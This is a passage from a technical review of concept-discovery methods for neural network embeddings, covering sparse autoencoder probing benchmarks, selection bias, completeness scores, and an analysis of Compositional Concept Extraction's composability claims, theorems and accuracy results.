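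The scores are also noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the SAEBench probing test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. At k = 1 the scores had a standard deviation of 0.009. To be distinguishable at the 95 percent level, two single runs must differ by about 3.93 standard deviations (2.78 for a sample of five, times √2 because both scores are noisy), or 0.035. At k = 5 the threshold is 0.012. However, a probe that uses many latents can make up for a mediocre dictionary. On synthetic data with known concepts, Chanin found that at k = 16 nearly every trained SAE detected single concepts with over 99 percent accuracy, even though the average cosine between learned and true concept vectors ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

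### Picking the winner by luck

A researcher who tries many dictionaries and reports the best one will usually find an improvement even if there is none. Suppose 50 dictionaries all have a true accuracy of 0.90, the same as the raw probe. With 900 test examples, each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 900) = 0.01. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of 50 lies on average 2.25 standard errors above the true value:

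| Dictionaries tried | Expected lead of the best, in standard errors | Expected measured accuracy of the best |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.900 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.912 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.923 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 0.927 |

If their errors were independent, the best of 50 dictionaries would look about 0.02 better than the raw probe through luck alone. In practice the errors are correlated, because all the dictionaries are tested on the same examples and tend to fail on the same hard ones. A correlation of 0.75 would halve the expected lead to about 0.011, which is still as large as many gains that papers report.

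Adding datasets does not help if the researcher picks the best dictionary separately on each one. Chance then adds 0.02 on every dataset, and the average over 100 datasets looks both positive and very precise. Choosing one dictionary by its average over all the datasets is much safer, because the lead expected from chance is divided by the square root of the number of datasets. With 100 independent datasets, it falls from 0.02 to about 0.002.

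Kantamneni and colleagues designed a procedure called the "quiver of arrows" to prevent this error. Each method is an arrow, and the quiver is the set of methods available to someone who has to build a classifier. For each dataset, they pick the method with the highest validation AUC and record the test AUC of that method only. They do this once with the baselines alone and once with the SAE probes added. The difference between the two test AUCs is the value of having SAE probes available. Here is an invented example:

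| Method | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression on raw activations | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Small neural network on raw activations | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| SAE probe, first dictionary | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| SAE probe, second dictionary | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Without SAE probes, logistic regression does best on the validation data and has a test AUC of 0.89. With SAE probes included, the second dictionary does best on the validation data and also has a test AUC of 0.89, so the gain is zero. Someone who chose by test AUC instead would have picked the first dictionary and reported a gain of 0.02.

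The procedure has limits. Adding several SAE probes to the quiver raises the chance that one does well on the validation data by luck and then does worse on the test data, which biases the comparison against SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also compared methods directly, without the quiver. On very small training sets, many methods reach a perfect validation AUC, so the tie-breaking rule decides which one is chosen, and theirs favoured SAE probes. They also used average test AUC over all 113 datasets to choose which SAEs and values of k to study. By the calculation above, luck should have little effect on a choice based on that many datasets.

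A more basic requirement is that the validation data resemble the test data. This requirement isn't met when some training labels are wrong or the test inputs come from a different source. In those cases, Kantamneni and colleagues did not use the quiver and instead compared logistic regression with one SAE probe.

### Completeness measures recovery

Some papers on concept discovery report a completeness score instead of a comparison with a raw probe. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced it to check whether a set of concepts is sufficient to explain a network's predictions. They split the network into a first part φ, which computes the embedding, and a second part h, which turns the embedding into a prediction. They then replace the embedding with the concept scores v(x), train a small network g to map those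 scores back into embedding space, and pass the result through h, which stays fixed. The score is

η = (accuracy of h(g(v(x))) − chance) / (accuracy of h(φ(x)) − chance)

In principle g is the best possible mapping, but in the experiments it was a network with 500 hidden units. A score of 0 means predictions from the concepts are no more accurate than random guessing, and 1 means they are as accurate as the original network's.

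On a set of film reviews, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97 for a network that was 90 percent accurate. With chance at 50 percent, this corresponds to an accuracy of 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 = 88.8 percent, which is impressive for four concepts but slightly worse than the original network. A perfect completeness score would only have matched the network, because completeness is the concepts' accuracy above chance divided by the network's accuracy above chance.

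The formula allows η to exceed 1, but that wouldn't show that the concepts improve classification. The mapping g is a network trained on the labels, so it could correct some of h's mistakes without help from the concepts. A fair test would train the same g on the raw embedding and compare the two accuracies.

A linear classifier may be unable to use the concepts even when their score is high, because g is nonlinear. Yeh and colleagues give an example in which the label is the exclusive-or of m independent yes-or-no concepts, so it is positive when an odd number of them are present. All m concepts together have a completeness of 1, but any m − 1 of them have a completeness of 0. When there are two or more concepts, each is equally common in both classes, so the best-fitting logistic regression gives every concept a weight of zero and does no better than chance. Sparse probing would fail too,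 because each concept has the same mean in both classes.

The score also tends to rise with the number of concepts, whatever they are. If the concept scores are plain dot products and the embedding has d dimensions, g can rebuild the embedding exactly from the scores for any d linearly independent vectors, even randomly drawn ones. Completeness is therefore most useful for detecting missing concepts. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) suggests that a user who sees a low score can look for more concepts.

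### A checklist

A claim that discovered concepts improve classification is much easier to trust if the comparison includes:

- A tuned probe on the raw embeddings, with the same labels, the same choice of layers and tokens, and as many settings tried as on the concept side. A small neural network on the same embeddings shows whether any gain comes from nonlinearity alone.
- A random dictionary of the same size. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, offer a ready-made version that fixes an SAE's concept vectors at random values and trains the rest as usual. If it does as well as the full SAE, the learned directions did not cause the gain.
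- A sweep over the number of concepts, up to the full dictionary where possible. A single value of k can flatter either side, and the number of concepts listed may exceed the number a classifier effectively uses.
- Several seeds, for training the dictionary as well as for the probe. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design with three seeds each, and on the standard probing test at k = 1 each seed produced a different winner.
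- Many datasets, with the method chosen on validation data. A newer version of the SAEBench probing test uses 113 datasets instead of five and also tunes the probe's penalty by cross-validation. Chanin found that it can reliably detect a difference of 0.004 at k = 1, compared with 0.035 for the original.
- A test set that differs from the training data in a known way, such as translated text, with the method fixed beforehand. New combinations of familiar concepts would be an especially relevant test, but Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts in natural language.

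## Why might concepts that combine matter more than concepts that are each accurate?

Many downstream tasks require combinations of concepts. Someone sorting bird photographs may want the small white ones, and a dictionary can contain a good vector for "small" and a good vector for "white" that don't work when combined. Stein and colleagues show this with PCA. The photographs nearest to its "white" and "small" vectors show white birds and small birds respectively, but the photographs nearest to the sum of the vectors don't show small white birds. They argue that a discovery method should therefore find concepts whose vectors can be added to represent combinations, as well as each identifying its own examples.

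Concepts that can be added together would also need fewer vectors. Ten colours and ten shapes make 100 combinations, which need only 20 vectors if the colour and shape vectors can be added, and up to 100 if they can't.

### What it means for concepts to combine

Write R(c) for the concept vector of c. Stein and colleagues call red and sphere *compositional* if there are positive weights w₁ and w₂ such that

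R(red sphere) = w₁R(red) + w₂R(sphere)

Each pair of concepts has the same weights for every image, so concept scores also combine as a weighted sum. The cosine score for "red sphere" is the score for red times w₁‖R(red)‖/‖R(red sphere)‖, plus the matching term for sphere. The definition is meant for concepts from different attributes, since no object is both red and blue all over.

A concept vector can separate its examples perfectly and still give the wrong concept when added to another vector. Stein and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of four images, in which the sum of "red" and "blue" is "red sphere". The numbers below reproduce the effect. The first number of each embedding represents colour and the second represents shape. The vector for red is (1, 0) and the vector for blue is (−0.8, 0.6).

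| Image | Embedding | Score for red | Score for blue | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red sphere | (1, 1) | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Red cube | (1, −1) | 1 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| Blue sphere | (−1, 1) | −1 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Blue cube | (−1, −1) | −1 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

The scores are dot products, but cosines would give the same order because all four embeddings have the same length. Both red images score higher than both blue images on red, and lower on blue, so each concept has an AUC of 1. But the blue vector also has a component towards spheres. When the colours nearly cancel in the sum, that component is most of what remains, so the red sphere scores highest although it isn't blue.

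This is only a limited warning, because nobody needs the sum of red and blue. People do need sums such as red plus sphere, and these are reliable in this two-dimensional layout. If a red vector and a sphere vector of length 1 each separate the four images perfectly, their sum ranks the red sphere first. With more dimensions this is not guaranteed, as a later example shows.

### Perpendicular between attributes

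To see what good concepts look like, Stein and colleagues built "true" concept vectors from labels. They used CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to embed computer-generated pictures from the CLEVR dataset, which showed simple objects in three colours and three shapes. The true vector for red is the average embedding of all red objects minus the average for the whole dataset. Colour vectors were roughly at right angles to shape vectors, but vectors for the same attribute, such as red and blue, were not at right angles to each other. They found the same pattern in 261 bird photographs labelled by colour and size, and in 1,125 statements labelled by topic and by whether they are true, which they embedded with the language model Llama 2.

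Existing methods don't reproduce this pattern, according to a summary on the DebugML blog. PCA makes all concepts perpendicular, even two colors such as red and blue, while ACE doesn't restrict the angles between concepts. Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE), the method Stein and colleagues propose, finds the concepts of one attribute, removes the subspace they lie in, and repeats the search in what is left. This guarantees that concepts of different attributes are perpendicular.

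Arithmetic mostly explains why the vectors within an attribute aren't at right angles. If each colour is equally common, the centred colour vectors sum to zero, so they can't all be perpendicular. Three vectors of equal length at equal angles that sum to zero have a cosine of −0.5 with each other, whatever network they come from, so we could learn something about CLIP only from the right angles between attributes.

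### Two measures

Stein and colleagues measure composability in two ways. One is how well the scores for the parts predict the combination. For example, they train a linear model to detect red spheres from the scores for "red" and "sphere", rank the images by its output, and compute the average precision. For each red sphere, this means taking the share of red spheres among the images ranked up to and including it, then averaging those shares. If the only two red spheres rank first and fourth, the shares are 1 and 0.5, and the average precision is 0.75. The mean average precision over all combinations is the MAP score.

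The other measure is a reconstruction score adapted from *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning* (Andreas, 2019). Andreas starts with inputs whose parts are known, such as colour and shape, and fixes a rule for combining vectors, such as addition. Andreas then searches for the part vectors whose combinations come closest to the network's actual representations. The remaining distance is the error, and a low error means that the same part vectors work for all the combinations. The rule has to be restricted in advance because, if every input has a unique description and the rule can be anything, some rule always gives an error of zero.

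Stein and colleagues turn this around. They take the part vectors from the discovery method and fit the weights, separately for every input. For an embedding z of a red sphere, the error is

min over λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0 of ‖z − λ₁R(red) − λ₂R(sphere)‖

and the score is the average error over the dataset. This is looser than their own definition, since two red spheres can use quite different amounts of red.

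### The scores

These are the MAP scores, where higher is better:

| Concepts | Objects (CLEVR) | Birds | Statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True concepts | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 |
| CCE | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 |
| PCA | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.891 | 0.650 | 0.533 |
| ACE | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.780 | 0.629 | 0.525 |
| Random vectors | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 |

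(Semi-NMF is a version of NMF that accepts embeddings with negative numbers. For the true concepts on CLEVR, the paper's text gives 0.971 where its table has 1.000.)

CCE matches the true concepts on CLEVR, but PCA is only 0.019 behind. On the birds, PCA scores higher than CCE by about twice the standard deviation of CCE's runs, and ACE and dictionary learning are level with it. On the statements, ACE is ahead by 0.006, well within its own variation. So on the more direct of the two measures, CCE, the method designed for composability, scores highest only on the artificial images. All the methods fall far short of the true concepts on the birds.

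CCE does better on reconstruction, where lower is better:

| Concepts | Objects (CLEVR) | Birds | Statements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True concepts | 3.162 | 0.462 | 3.743 |
| CCE | 3.163 | 0.459 | 3.689 |
| Dictionary learning | 3.367 | 0.498 | 3.708 |
| ACE | 3.474 | 0.496 | 3.727 |
| PCA | 3.684 | 0.472 | 3.975 |
| Semi-NMF | 3.716 | 0.495 | 3.781 |
| Random vectors | 4.925 | 0.545 | 4.348 |

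CCE has the best score of any discovery method on all three datasets. However, on the statements, CCE, dictionary learning and ACE all beat the true concepts as well. This is possible because the "true" vectors are averages of labelled examples, which are not necessarily the best vectors for rebuilding embeddings. A method can lower its error by finding directions along which the embeddings vary a lot, whether or not those directions match the labels better. That seems to have happened here, since CCE rebuilds the statements better than the true concepts do (3.689 against 3.743) but predicts their combinations worse (0.545 against 0.625).

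The concepts also leave most of each embedding unexplained. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions explain almost none of an embedding, so the error in the random row is close to the average embedding length. Compared with that row, the true concepts reduce the error by 36 percent on CLEVR, 15 percent on the birds and 14 percent on the statements. CCE's result on CLEVR may also be less secure than it looks. In tests of the method's components, Stein and colleagues report 3.41 for the complete method, with a standard deviation of 0.18, which would put it slightly behind dictionary learning.

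### Accuracy explains much of the result

To show that composability matters beyond accuracy, one would need to compare methods whose individual concepts are equally accurate but compose unequally well. CCE's individual concepts are also the most accurate, so comparing it with the other methods doesn't separate the two effects. On CLEVR, the average cosine similarity between its concept vectors and the true ones is 0.992, against 0.745 for dictionary learning, the next best method. CCE also leads on the birds (0.770 against 0.719 for ACE) and on the statements (0.804 against 0.686 for dictionary learning). If its concepts help a classifier, either their accuracy or their composability could be the reason.

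Stein and colleagues' main evidence for distinguishing accurate concepts from ones that combine well is NMF on CLEVR. Its concepts detect their own examples with an average AUC of 0.907 but compose poorly. However, the AUC differs greatly between colours and shapes. The table below gives the average for each, calculated from the figures in their appendix. The last column shows how well the best single vector in each dictionary detects a combination such as "green cube", without adding vectors together.

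| Method | Colours (AUC) | Shapes (AUC) | Combinations from their parts (MAP) | Combinations from one vector (AUC) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCE | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.915 |
| PCA | 0.984 | 0.983 | 0.981 | 0.932 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.779 | 0.995 | 0.891 | 0.963 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.816 | 0.999 | 0.780 | 0.986 |

NMF detects shapes almost perfectly but colours rather badly. A "red" vector that ranks the wrong object first almost one time in five will predict red cubes poorly even if there is no problem with how the concepts combine. CCE and PCA detect both shape and colour well and also predict the combinations well.

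One comparison does support Stein and colleagues. Dictionary learning is slightly worse than semi-NMF on colours and on shapes, but better on combinations by 0.11, which is much larger than the variation between runs. So AUC doesn't measure everything that matters. Neither does closeness to the true vectors, since PCA has the lowest cosines of these five methods on all three datasets (0.580 on CLEVR) but the best MAP score on the birds.

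The last column ranks the methods in the reverse order of the MAP column. Semi-NMF is worst at building combinations from parts, but its dictionary contains nearly perfect detectors for the combinations themselves. A classifier that receives the whole dictionary can use the "green cube" vector directly, without adding "green" to "cube". This works with nine combinations, but it fails when there are more combinations than vectors or when the task requires a combination that was absent from the data used for discovery.

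### What the theorems establish

Stein and colleagues also argue from theory that composability is associated with right angles between the vectors for different attributes. Their main theorem assumes that the vector for each combination is drawn independently from a spherical normal distribution, so "red sphere" has no more in common with "red cube" than with "blue cube". The vector for each part, such as red, is the average of all the combinations containing it, minus the overall average. In high dimensions, colour vectors are then nearly perpendicular to shape vectors. A corollary is that each combination's vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors for its two parts.

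The right angles do follow, but the sum doesn't, and a short calculation that Stein and colleagues leave out shows by how much it fails. Take l colours and l′ shapes. The ll′ combination vectors can differ from their overall average in ll′ − 1 independent ways. Colour averages account for l − 1 of these and shape averages for l′ − 1. The remaining (l − 1)(l′ − 1) are peculiar to single combinations. Because the vectors are random, the variance is spread evenly over all of them, so the parts explain on average this share of it:

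(l + l′ − 2) / (ll′ − 1)

The explained share is 4/8, or half, for three colours and three shapes, and 18/99, or 18 percent, for ten of each. The proof of the corollary includes the claim that a combination is correlated with its own parts and with no others. It is wrong about the other parts. The centred colour vectors sum to zero, so a combination that correlates positively with its own colour must correlate negatively with the other colours taken together. In the three-by-three case, the cosines are about 0.47 with its own colour and −0.24 with each of the others. A combination is correlated with its own parts, but that is not enough, because a correlation can be well above zero and still leave most of a vector unexplained, as in the ten-by-ten case.

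The calculation also shows that right angles appear under the theorem's assumption, even though the combinations share nothing. So the right angles between CLIP's colour and shape vectors are not evidence that it represents a red sphere by combining red and sphere. One also has to check that adding the colour and shape vectors gives a good fit to the vectors for the combinations.

A theorem in their appendix drops the random vectors. It takes concept vectors of length 1, perpendicular between attributes, and assumes that each ranks perfectly, so that every red object scores higher on red than every object that isn't red. It concludes that the sum of red and sphere perfectly ranks the red spheres. The following scores satisfy all the conditions and contradict the conclusion:

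| Image | Score for red | Score for sphere | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red sphere | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Red cube | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Blue sphere | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Blue cube | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Both red objects score at least 0.5 on red, and both blue objects score at most 0.4. Both spheres score at least 0.5 on sphere, and both cubes score at most 0.4. Yet the red cube's two scores add up to more than the red sphere's. The proof subtracts the red cube's scores from the red sphere's and assumes both differences are positive. But both objects are red, so the cube can score higher on red than the sphere does. Here the differences are −0.4 for red and 0.1 for sphere.

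No linear classifier on these two scores can separate the red sphere from the other three images, whatever its weights, because the red sphere's scores place it inside the triangle formed by the other three. A rule that requires more than 0.45 on red and more than 0.45 on sphere classifies all four images correctly. Individual accuracy is therefore enough for someone who checks each concept separately, but not for a classifier that adds their scores.

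The theorem holds with an extra condition. A concept's *gap* is its lowest score among images that have it minus its highest score among images that don't. Its *spread* is its highest score minus its lowest among images that have it. The sum ranks correctly if each concept's gap is larger than the other concept's spread. A red cube can then score above a red sphere on red by at most red's spread, but it scores below on sphere by at least sphere's gap, so its sum is lower. In the table, both gaps are 0.1 and red's spread is 0.4, so the condition fails.

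Composability can be seen as a stricter kind of accuracy. A concept for red has a perfect AUC if every red object scores above every other object. For sums to work, red objects should also score about the same as one another, whatever their shape.

### How compositional real embeddings are

Newer theory describes the geometry in which this works perfectly. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, start from what a user would want from linear probes on a frozen network. Probes trained on some combinations of concepts should label all the others correctly, and training them on a different permitted set of combinations should leave their predicted probabilities unchanged. For concepts with two values each and probes trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss, they prove that every embedding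 must then be a sum of one vector per attribute:

z(red sphere) = u(red) + u(sphere)

They also prove that the change from blue to red must be perpendicular to the change from cube to sphere. The proof uses the fact that gradient descent on separable data approaches the boundary with the widest margin. If that boundary has to stay the same for every permitted training set, all the training points must lie on the margin, so switching the colour always moves the embedding by the same amount. Conversely, an embedding with this geometry generalises to new combinations.

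This geometry meets the repaired condition automatically. If the red score is the dot product with the change from blue to red, red spheres and red cubes receive the same score, so the spread is zero.

Real networks partly fit this pattern. Uselis and colleagues fitted such sums to embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP (a similar image-and-text network) and DINO (which learns from images alone). The sums explained 40 to 60 percent of the variance, against 12 to 42 percent for a random baseline. These figures cover only the part of the embedding that the probes use, which leaves out everything unrelated to the labelled concepts. A baseline well above zero is expected, since such sums explain 50 percent of the variance even in unrelated random vectors in the three-by-three case. The average cosine between directions from different attributes was about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained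 network. Networks with better-fitting sums also did better on combinations withheld from the probes.

These results come from probes trained with labels on raw embeddings, which limits how far they support concept discovery. The probes can combine concepts without a dictionary, so discovery could help them only by finding the component concepts in advance and reducing the number of labels needed.

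### Earlier evidence on separated factors

Researchers had already spent years testing a closely related idea, that later tasks would need fewer labels if new networks learned disentangled codes (one number per factor) from unlabelled images. Most used variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few noisy numbers and rebuild it from them. A penalty, often weighted by a parameter called β, pushes those numbers to be independent.

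The largest of these studies, *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018), proves that no method can identify the factors from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the model and the data. Any set of independent factors can be completely mixed in infinitely many ways without changing the distribution of the images. For example, rotating two independent normal variables with the same variance by 45 degrees gives two new independent normal variables, and no one can tell from the data which pair is the real one.

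Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The choice of method explained only 37 percent of the variation in disentanglement scores. Adding the strength of the penalty brought this to 59 percent, and the rest was due to the random seed. For the downstream test, they predicted the factors from each code with 100 and with 10,000 labelled examples, then divided the first accuracy by the second. More disentangled codes did not reliably have a better ratio. But this ratio can miss improvements. If a code raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.66 with few labels and from 0.80 to 0.88 with many, its ratio stays at 0.75. They also advise caution because few of their models disentangled the factors well. In the abstract of a longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), they write more mildly that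 disentanglement does not "necessarily" reduce the number of examples needed.

van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019), in *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, found a benefit on a harder task. They used puzzles like those in IQ tests, where one picture is missing from a three-by-three grid and the solver must choose among six answers. Solving them requires noticing which factors stay constant along a row, so a code that keeps factors apart should help. They trained 3,600 puzzle-solving networks on codes from 360 models. Early in training, the networks with more disentangled codes were clearly more accurate. By the end, the correlation between disentanglement and accuracy had mostly disappeared, and how well a code could rebuild the image mattered more.

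"Few samples" here means about 640,000 puzzles, since the advantage lasted for about 20,000 training steps of 32 new puzzles each. A linear probe with 100 labels is a very different learner, but the pattern still fits the prediction that such gains shrink as examples are added. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020) repeated the experiment with codes learned from weak supervision and again found a benefit only at small sample sizes.

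The study closest to Stein and colleagues' argument found evidence against disentanglement. In *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022) trained autoencoders without labels on 10 percent of the possible combinations of factors such as shape, size and position. They then fitted linear models with at most 1,000 labelled images and tested them on the other 90 percent. A higher β, which should separate the factors more, made the results worse, and a β of zero usually worked best. Scores on four standard disentanglement measures had no positive correlation with accuracy on new combinations. The layers just before or after the compressed code also gave better features than the code itself.

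A likely reason is that β pushes the factors apart but also limits how much information the code can hold, and a linear model can't recover information missing from the code. Concept discovery on a frozen network faces the same trade-off when the dictionary is small. Xu, Niethammer and Raffel also tested autoencoders that pass a sequence of discrete symbols, somewhat like words, between the two halves of the network. These autoencoders' features generalised better than those of the disentangling models, especially with few labels. The failure therefore comes from one way of seeking compositional structure and does not show that such structure is useless.

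Andreas found a similar complication in a communication game. One network described a pair of objects in a short string of characters, and another had to identify the objects from it. Over 100 pairs of networks, those with more compositional languages lost less performance on new objects but received less reward overall. Some languages with poor compositionality scores also generalised well. Many of the more compositional languages were trivial. If a speaker sends the same message for everything, its language is easy to reconstruct from simple parts, but the listener learns nothing about the objects. Any reconstruction score can have this problem, so it needs to be reported with a measure of how much the concepts reveal about the labels.

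Later work has not settled whether disentanglement improves generalisation. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) cites studies in which the two did not go together and others in which disentanglement helped in specific settings. A network can fail to generalise even when its inputs are perfectly separated. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave an image-generating network the exact horizontal and vertical position of a blurred spot to draw. During training it saw every horizontal and every vertical position, but not the combinations in one region of the image. When asked for a spot in that region, it drew several spots, blending memorised images that shared one coordinate with the target. Its later layers had mixed the two coordinates together again. This problem arises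 mainly when a deeper network takes the concepts as input, because a linear classifier on concept scores has no later layers in which to mix them.

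## Did compositional concepts raise accuracy?

Stein and colleagues claim that CCE's concepts give better classifiers than any other unsupervised method's concepts on all four datasets they tried, and that CCE also beats the raw embeddings "by a large margin" on two of them. Their numbers support the first claim on three datasets, with CCE ahead by less than one percentage point on each. For the second claim, they published a chart without numbers, and even a large margin would be weak evidence that composability caused the improvement.

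### How CCE finds its concepts

CCE starts from a matrix Z of embeddings, with one row per input. The researcher chooses M, the number of attributes to look for, K, the number of concepts in each, and S, the number of dimensions that each attribute may occupy. For each attribute, the method then does the following:

1. Pick a starting subspace with S dimensions. A matrix P with S perpendicular columns of length 1 describes it, and ZP gives the position of every input inside it.
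2. Cluster the inputs inside the subspace with spherical k-means, which assigns each input to the centre that makes the smallest angle with it. The K centres are the candidate concepts.
3. Hold the clusters fixed and adjust the subspace slightly, so that the clusters become tighter and further apart.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes much, then add the K centres to the dictionary.
5. Subtract from every embedding the part that lies in the subspace, which turns Z into Z − ZPPᵀ, and look for the next attribute in what is left.

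Step 3 relies on the *silhouette score*. For one input, a is the average distance to the other members of its cluster, and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The input's silhouette is (b − a) / max(a, b). It is close to 1 if the input's cluster is tight and well separated, and negative if the input lies closer to another cluster than to its own. Sil is the average silhouette over all inputs.

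The small set of embeddings below illustrates the procedure. The first number in each embedding represents colour and the second represents shape. K is 2 and S is 1, so each subspace is a line. The starting line happens to be tilted 30 degrees from the colour axis.

| Image | Embedding | Position on the tilted line | Position on the colour axis | What is left after removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
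| Red sphere | (1, 1) | 1.37 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| Red cube | (1, −1) | 0.37 | 1 | (0, −1) |
| Blue sphere | (−1, 1) | −0.37 | −1 | (0, 1) |
| Blue cube | (−1, −1) | −1.37 | −1 | (0, −1) |

On the tilted line, clustering already separates red from blue, but the average silhouette is only 0.37 because the red cube and the blue sphere are close together. Turning the line towards the colour axis raises the silhouette to 1. CCE then removes colour, leaving only shape for the second round to find. If the line had started closer to the shape axis, the method would have found shapes first.

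With real embeddings, the silhouette alone is too easy to satisfy. The labelled subset of bird photographs has 261 images, and CLIP's embeddings have at least 512 numbers. If the embeddings are linearly independent, there is a direction that puts any half of the birds at +1 and the other half at −1, so even an arbitrary split can get a perfect silhouette. Stein and colleagues therefore add a second term to the objective:

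maximise over P and L: Sil(ZP, L) + Σₖ cos(CₖPᵀ, Ĉₖ)

L is the assignment of inputs to clusters, CₖPᵀ is the centre of cluster k in the full embedding space, and Ĉₖ is the average full embedding of that cluster's members. The term penalises a subspace whose centres point away from the actual averages. On the artificial CLEVR images, dropping the term lowered the average cosine between CCE's vectors and the true ones from 0.99 to 0.78. Replacing the silhouette with a cross-entropy clustering loss lowered the cosine from 0.99 to 0.89 on CLEVR and from 0.81 to 0.75 on the statements, but made almost no difference on the birds. CCE recovered "red" less well as Stein and colleagues removed red objects from the data, so it does best when the concepts of an attribute are about equally common.

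The attributes are perpendicular because of step 5, although the published pseudocode doesn't strictly guarantee this. It doesn't require a new subspace to start inside the space that remains after CCE removes the earlier subspaces, so a new concept vector could keep some component in a removed subspace. The centroid term discourages this because the averages Ĉₖ lie entirely in the remaining space.

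The method also requires users to specify how the concepts are organised, which nobody knows for an ordinary dataset. On CLEVR, Stein and colleagues set K to 3, the true number of colours and of shapes. On the labelled statements, they used a different K in each round (4, 2 and 3).

### CCE against other discovery methods

The classification study used four full datasets: 11,788 bird photographs (CUB), 10,015 images of skin lesions (HAM10000), 4,127 true or false statements (Truth) and 18,846 newsgroup posts (News). The image embeddings came from CLIP, and the text embeddings came from the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Stein and colleagues varied the number of concepts each method gave the linear classifier, and reported exact accuracies for the largest number. Judging by their settings for K and M, that was 100 concepts for birds, 500 for lesions, 120 for statements and 450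 for posts.

| Method | Birds | Statements | Lesions | Posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CCE | 76.49 ± 0.47 | 87.888 ± 0.001 | 80.05 ± 0.01 | 61.670 ± 0.003 |
| Semi-NMF | 75.81 ± 0.11 | 87.355 ± 0.001 | 76.30 ± 0.03 | 62.215 ± 0.002 |
| Dictionary learning | 75.33 ± 0.07 | 87.500 ± 0.002 | 79.65 ± 0.01 | 61.015 ± 0.002 |
| ACE | 74.99 ± 0.06 | 87.161 ± 0.001 | 78.67 ± 0.12 | 57.019 ± 0.004 |
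| PCA | 72.71 ± 0.01 | 87.137 ± 0.000 | 77.42 ± 0.01 | 62.029 ± 0.001 |

CCE leads on birds by 0.68 points, on lesions by 0.40 and on statements by 0.39. On posts it comes third, 0.55 points behind semi-NMF and 0.36 behind PCA. Stein and colleagues nevertheless describe CCE as "eventually outperforming all the unsupervised baseline methods" on every dataset. The same sentence appears in an undated draft of theirs that has no accuracy table, so they probably wrote it before they had these numbers and didn't revise it.

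The text and table also disagree about Concept Transformer, a method that learns its concepts while training on the task labels. According to the text, it matches CCE on lesions at 500 concepts, but in the table its accuracy is 72.71 percent, more than seven points below CCE's. Although this error understates CCE's advantage, it is another reason to trust the table over the text.

The composability rankings also changed between the draft and the published paper, so they are weak evidence. In the draft, CCE had the highest MAP score of any discovery method on both the birds and the statements. In the published paper, PCA leads on the birds and ACE leads on the statements.

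On birds, CCE's lead is 1.4 times the combined standard deviation of the two methods, and CCE varies more from run to run than any other method in the column. The reported standard deviations for statements and posts are implausibly small. With 4,127 statements in total, changing a single answer moves the accuracy by at least 0.024 points, so a standard deviation of 0.001 points would require hundreds of nearly identical runs. Stein and colleagues probably gave these values as fractions, which makes 0.001 a tenth of a percentage point. If so, CCE leads on statements by 1.7 combined standard deviations and trails semi-NMF on posts by 1.5.

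Variation between runs also leaves out the luck of which inputs ended up in the test set. The paper doesn't state how it split the data, but suppose a fifth of each dataset was for testing, and suppose that on one test input in ten, one of the two classifiers is right and the other wrong. The margins then look like this:

| Dataset | CCE minus the best other method, in points | The same margin in test inputs | Standard error of the difference, in points |
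| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds | +0.68 | 16 | 0.65 |
| Statements | +0.39 | 3 | 1.10 |
| Lesions | +0.40 | 8 | 0.71 |
| Posts | −0.55 | 21 | 0.52 |

None of these is much more than one standard error, and the lead on statements comes down to about three sentences.

Comparing CCE with the best rival on each dataset is a little unfair to it, though, because the rival changes. Someone choosing one method for all four tasks would do best with CCE, which averages 76.5 percent. Dictionary learning is next with 75.9, and CCE beats it on every dataset, by between 0.39 and 1.16 points. CCE was also never far behind the best method, while semi-NMF trailed by almost four points on lesions and ACE by more than four on posts. So CCE is probably a slightly better source of features than the alternatives when the dictionary is large.

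The small gaps are not surprising, since most of these methods, as Rocchi and colleagues note, differ only in their constraints.

### The margin over raw embeddings

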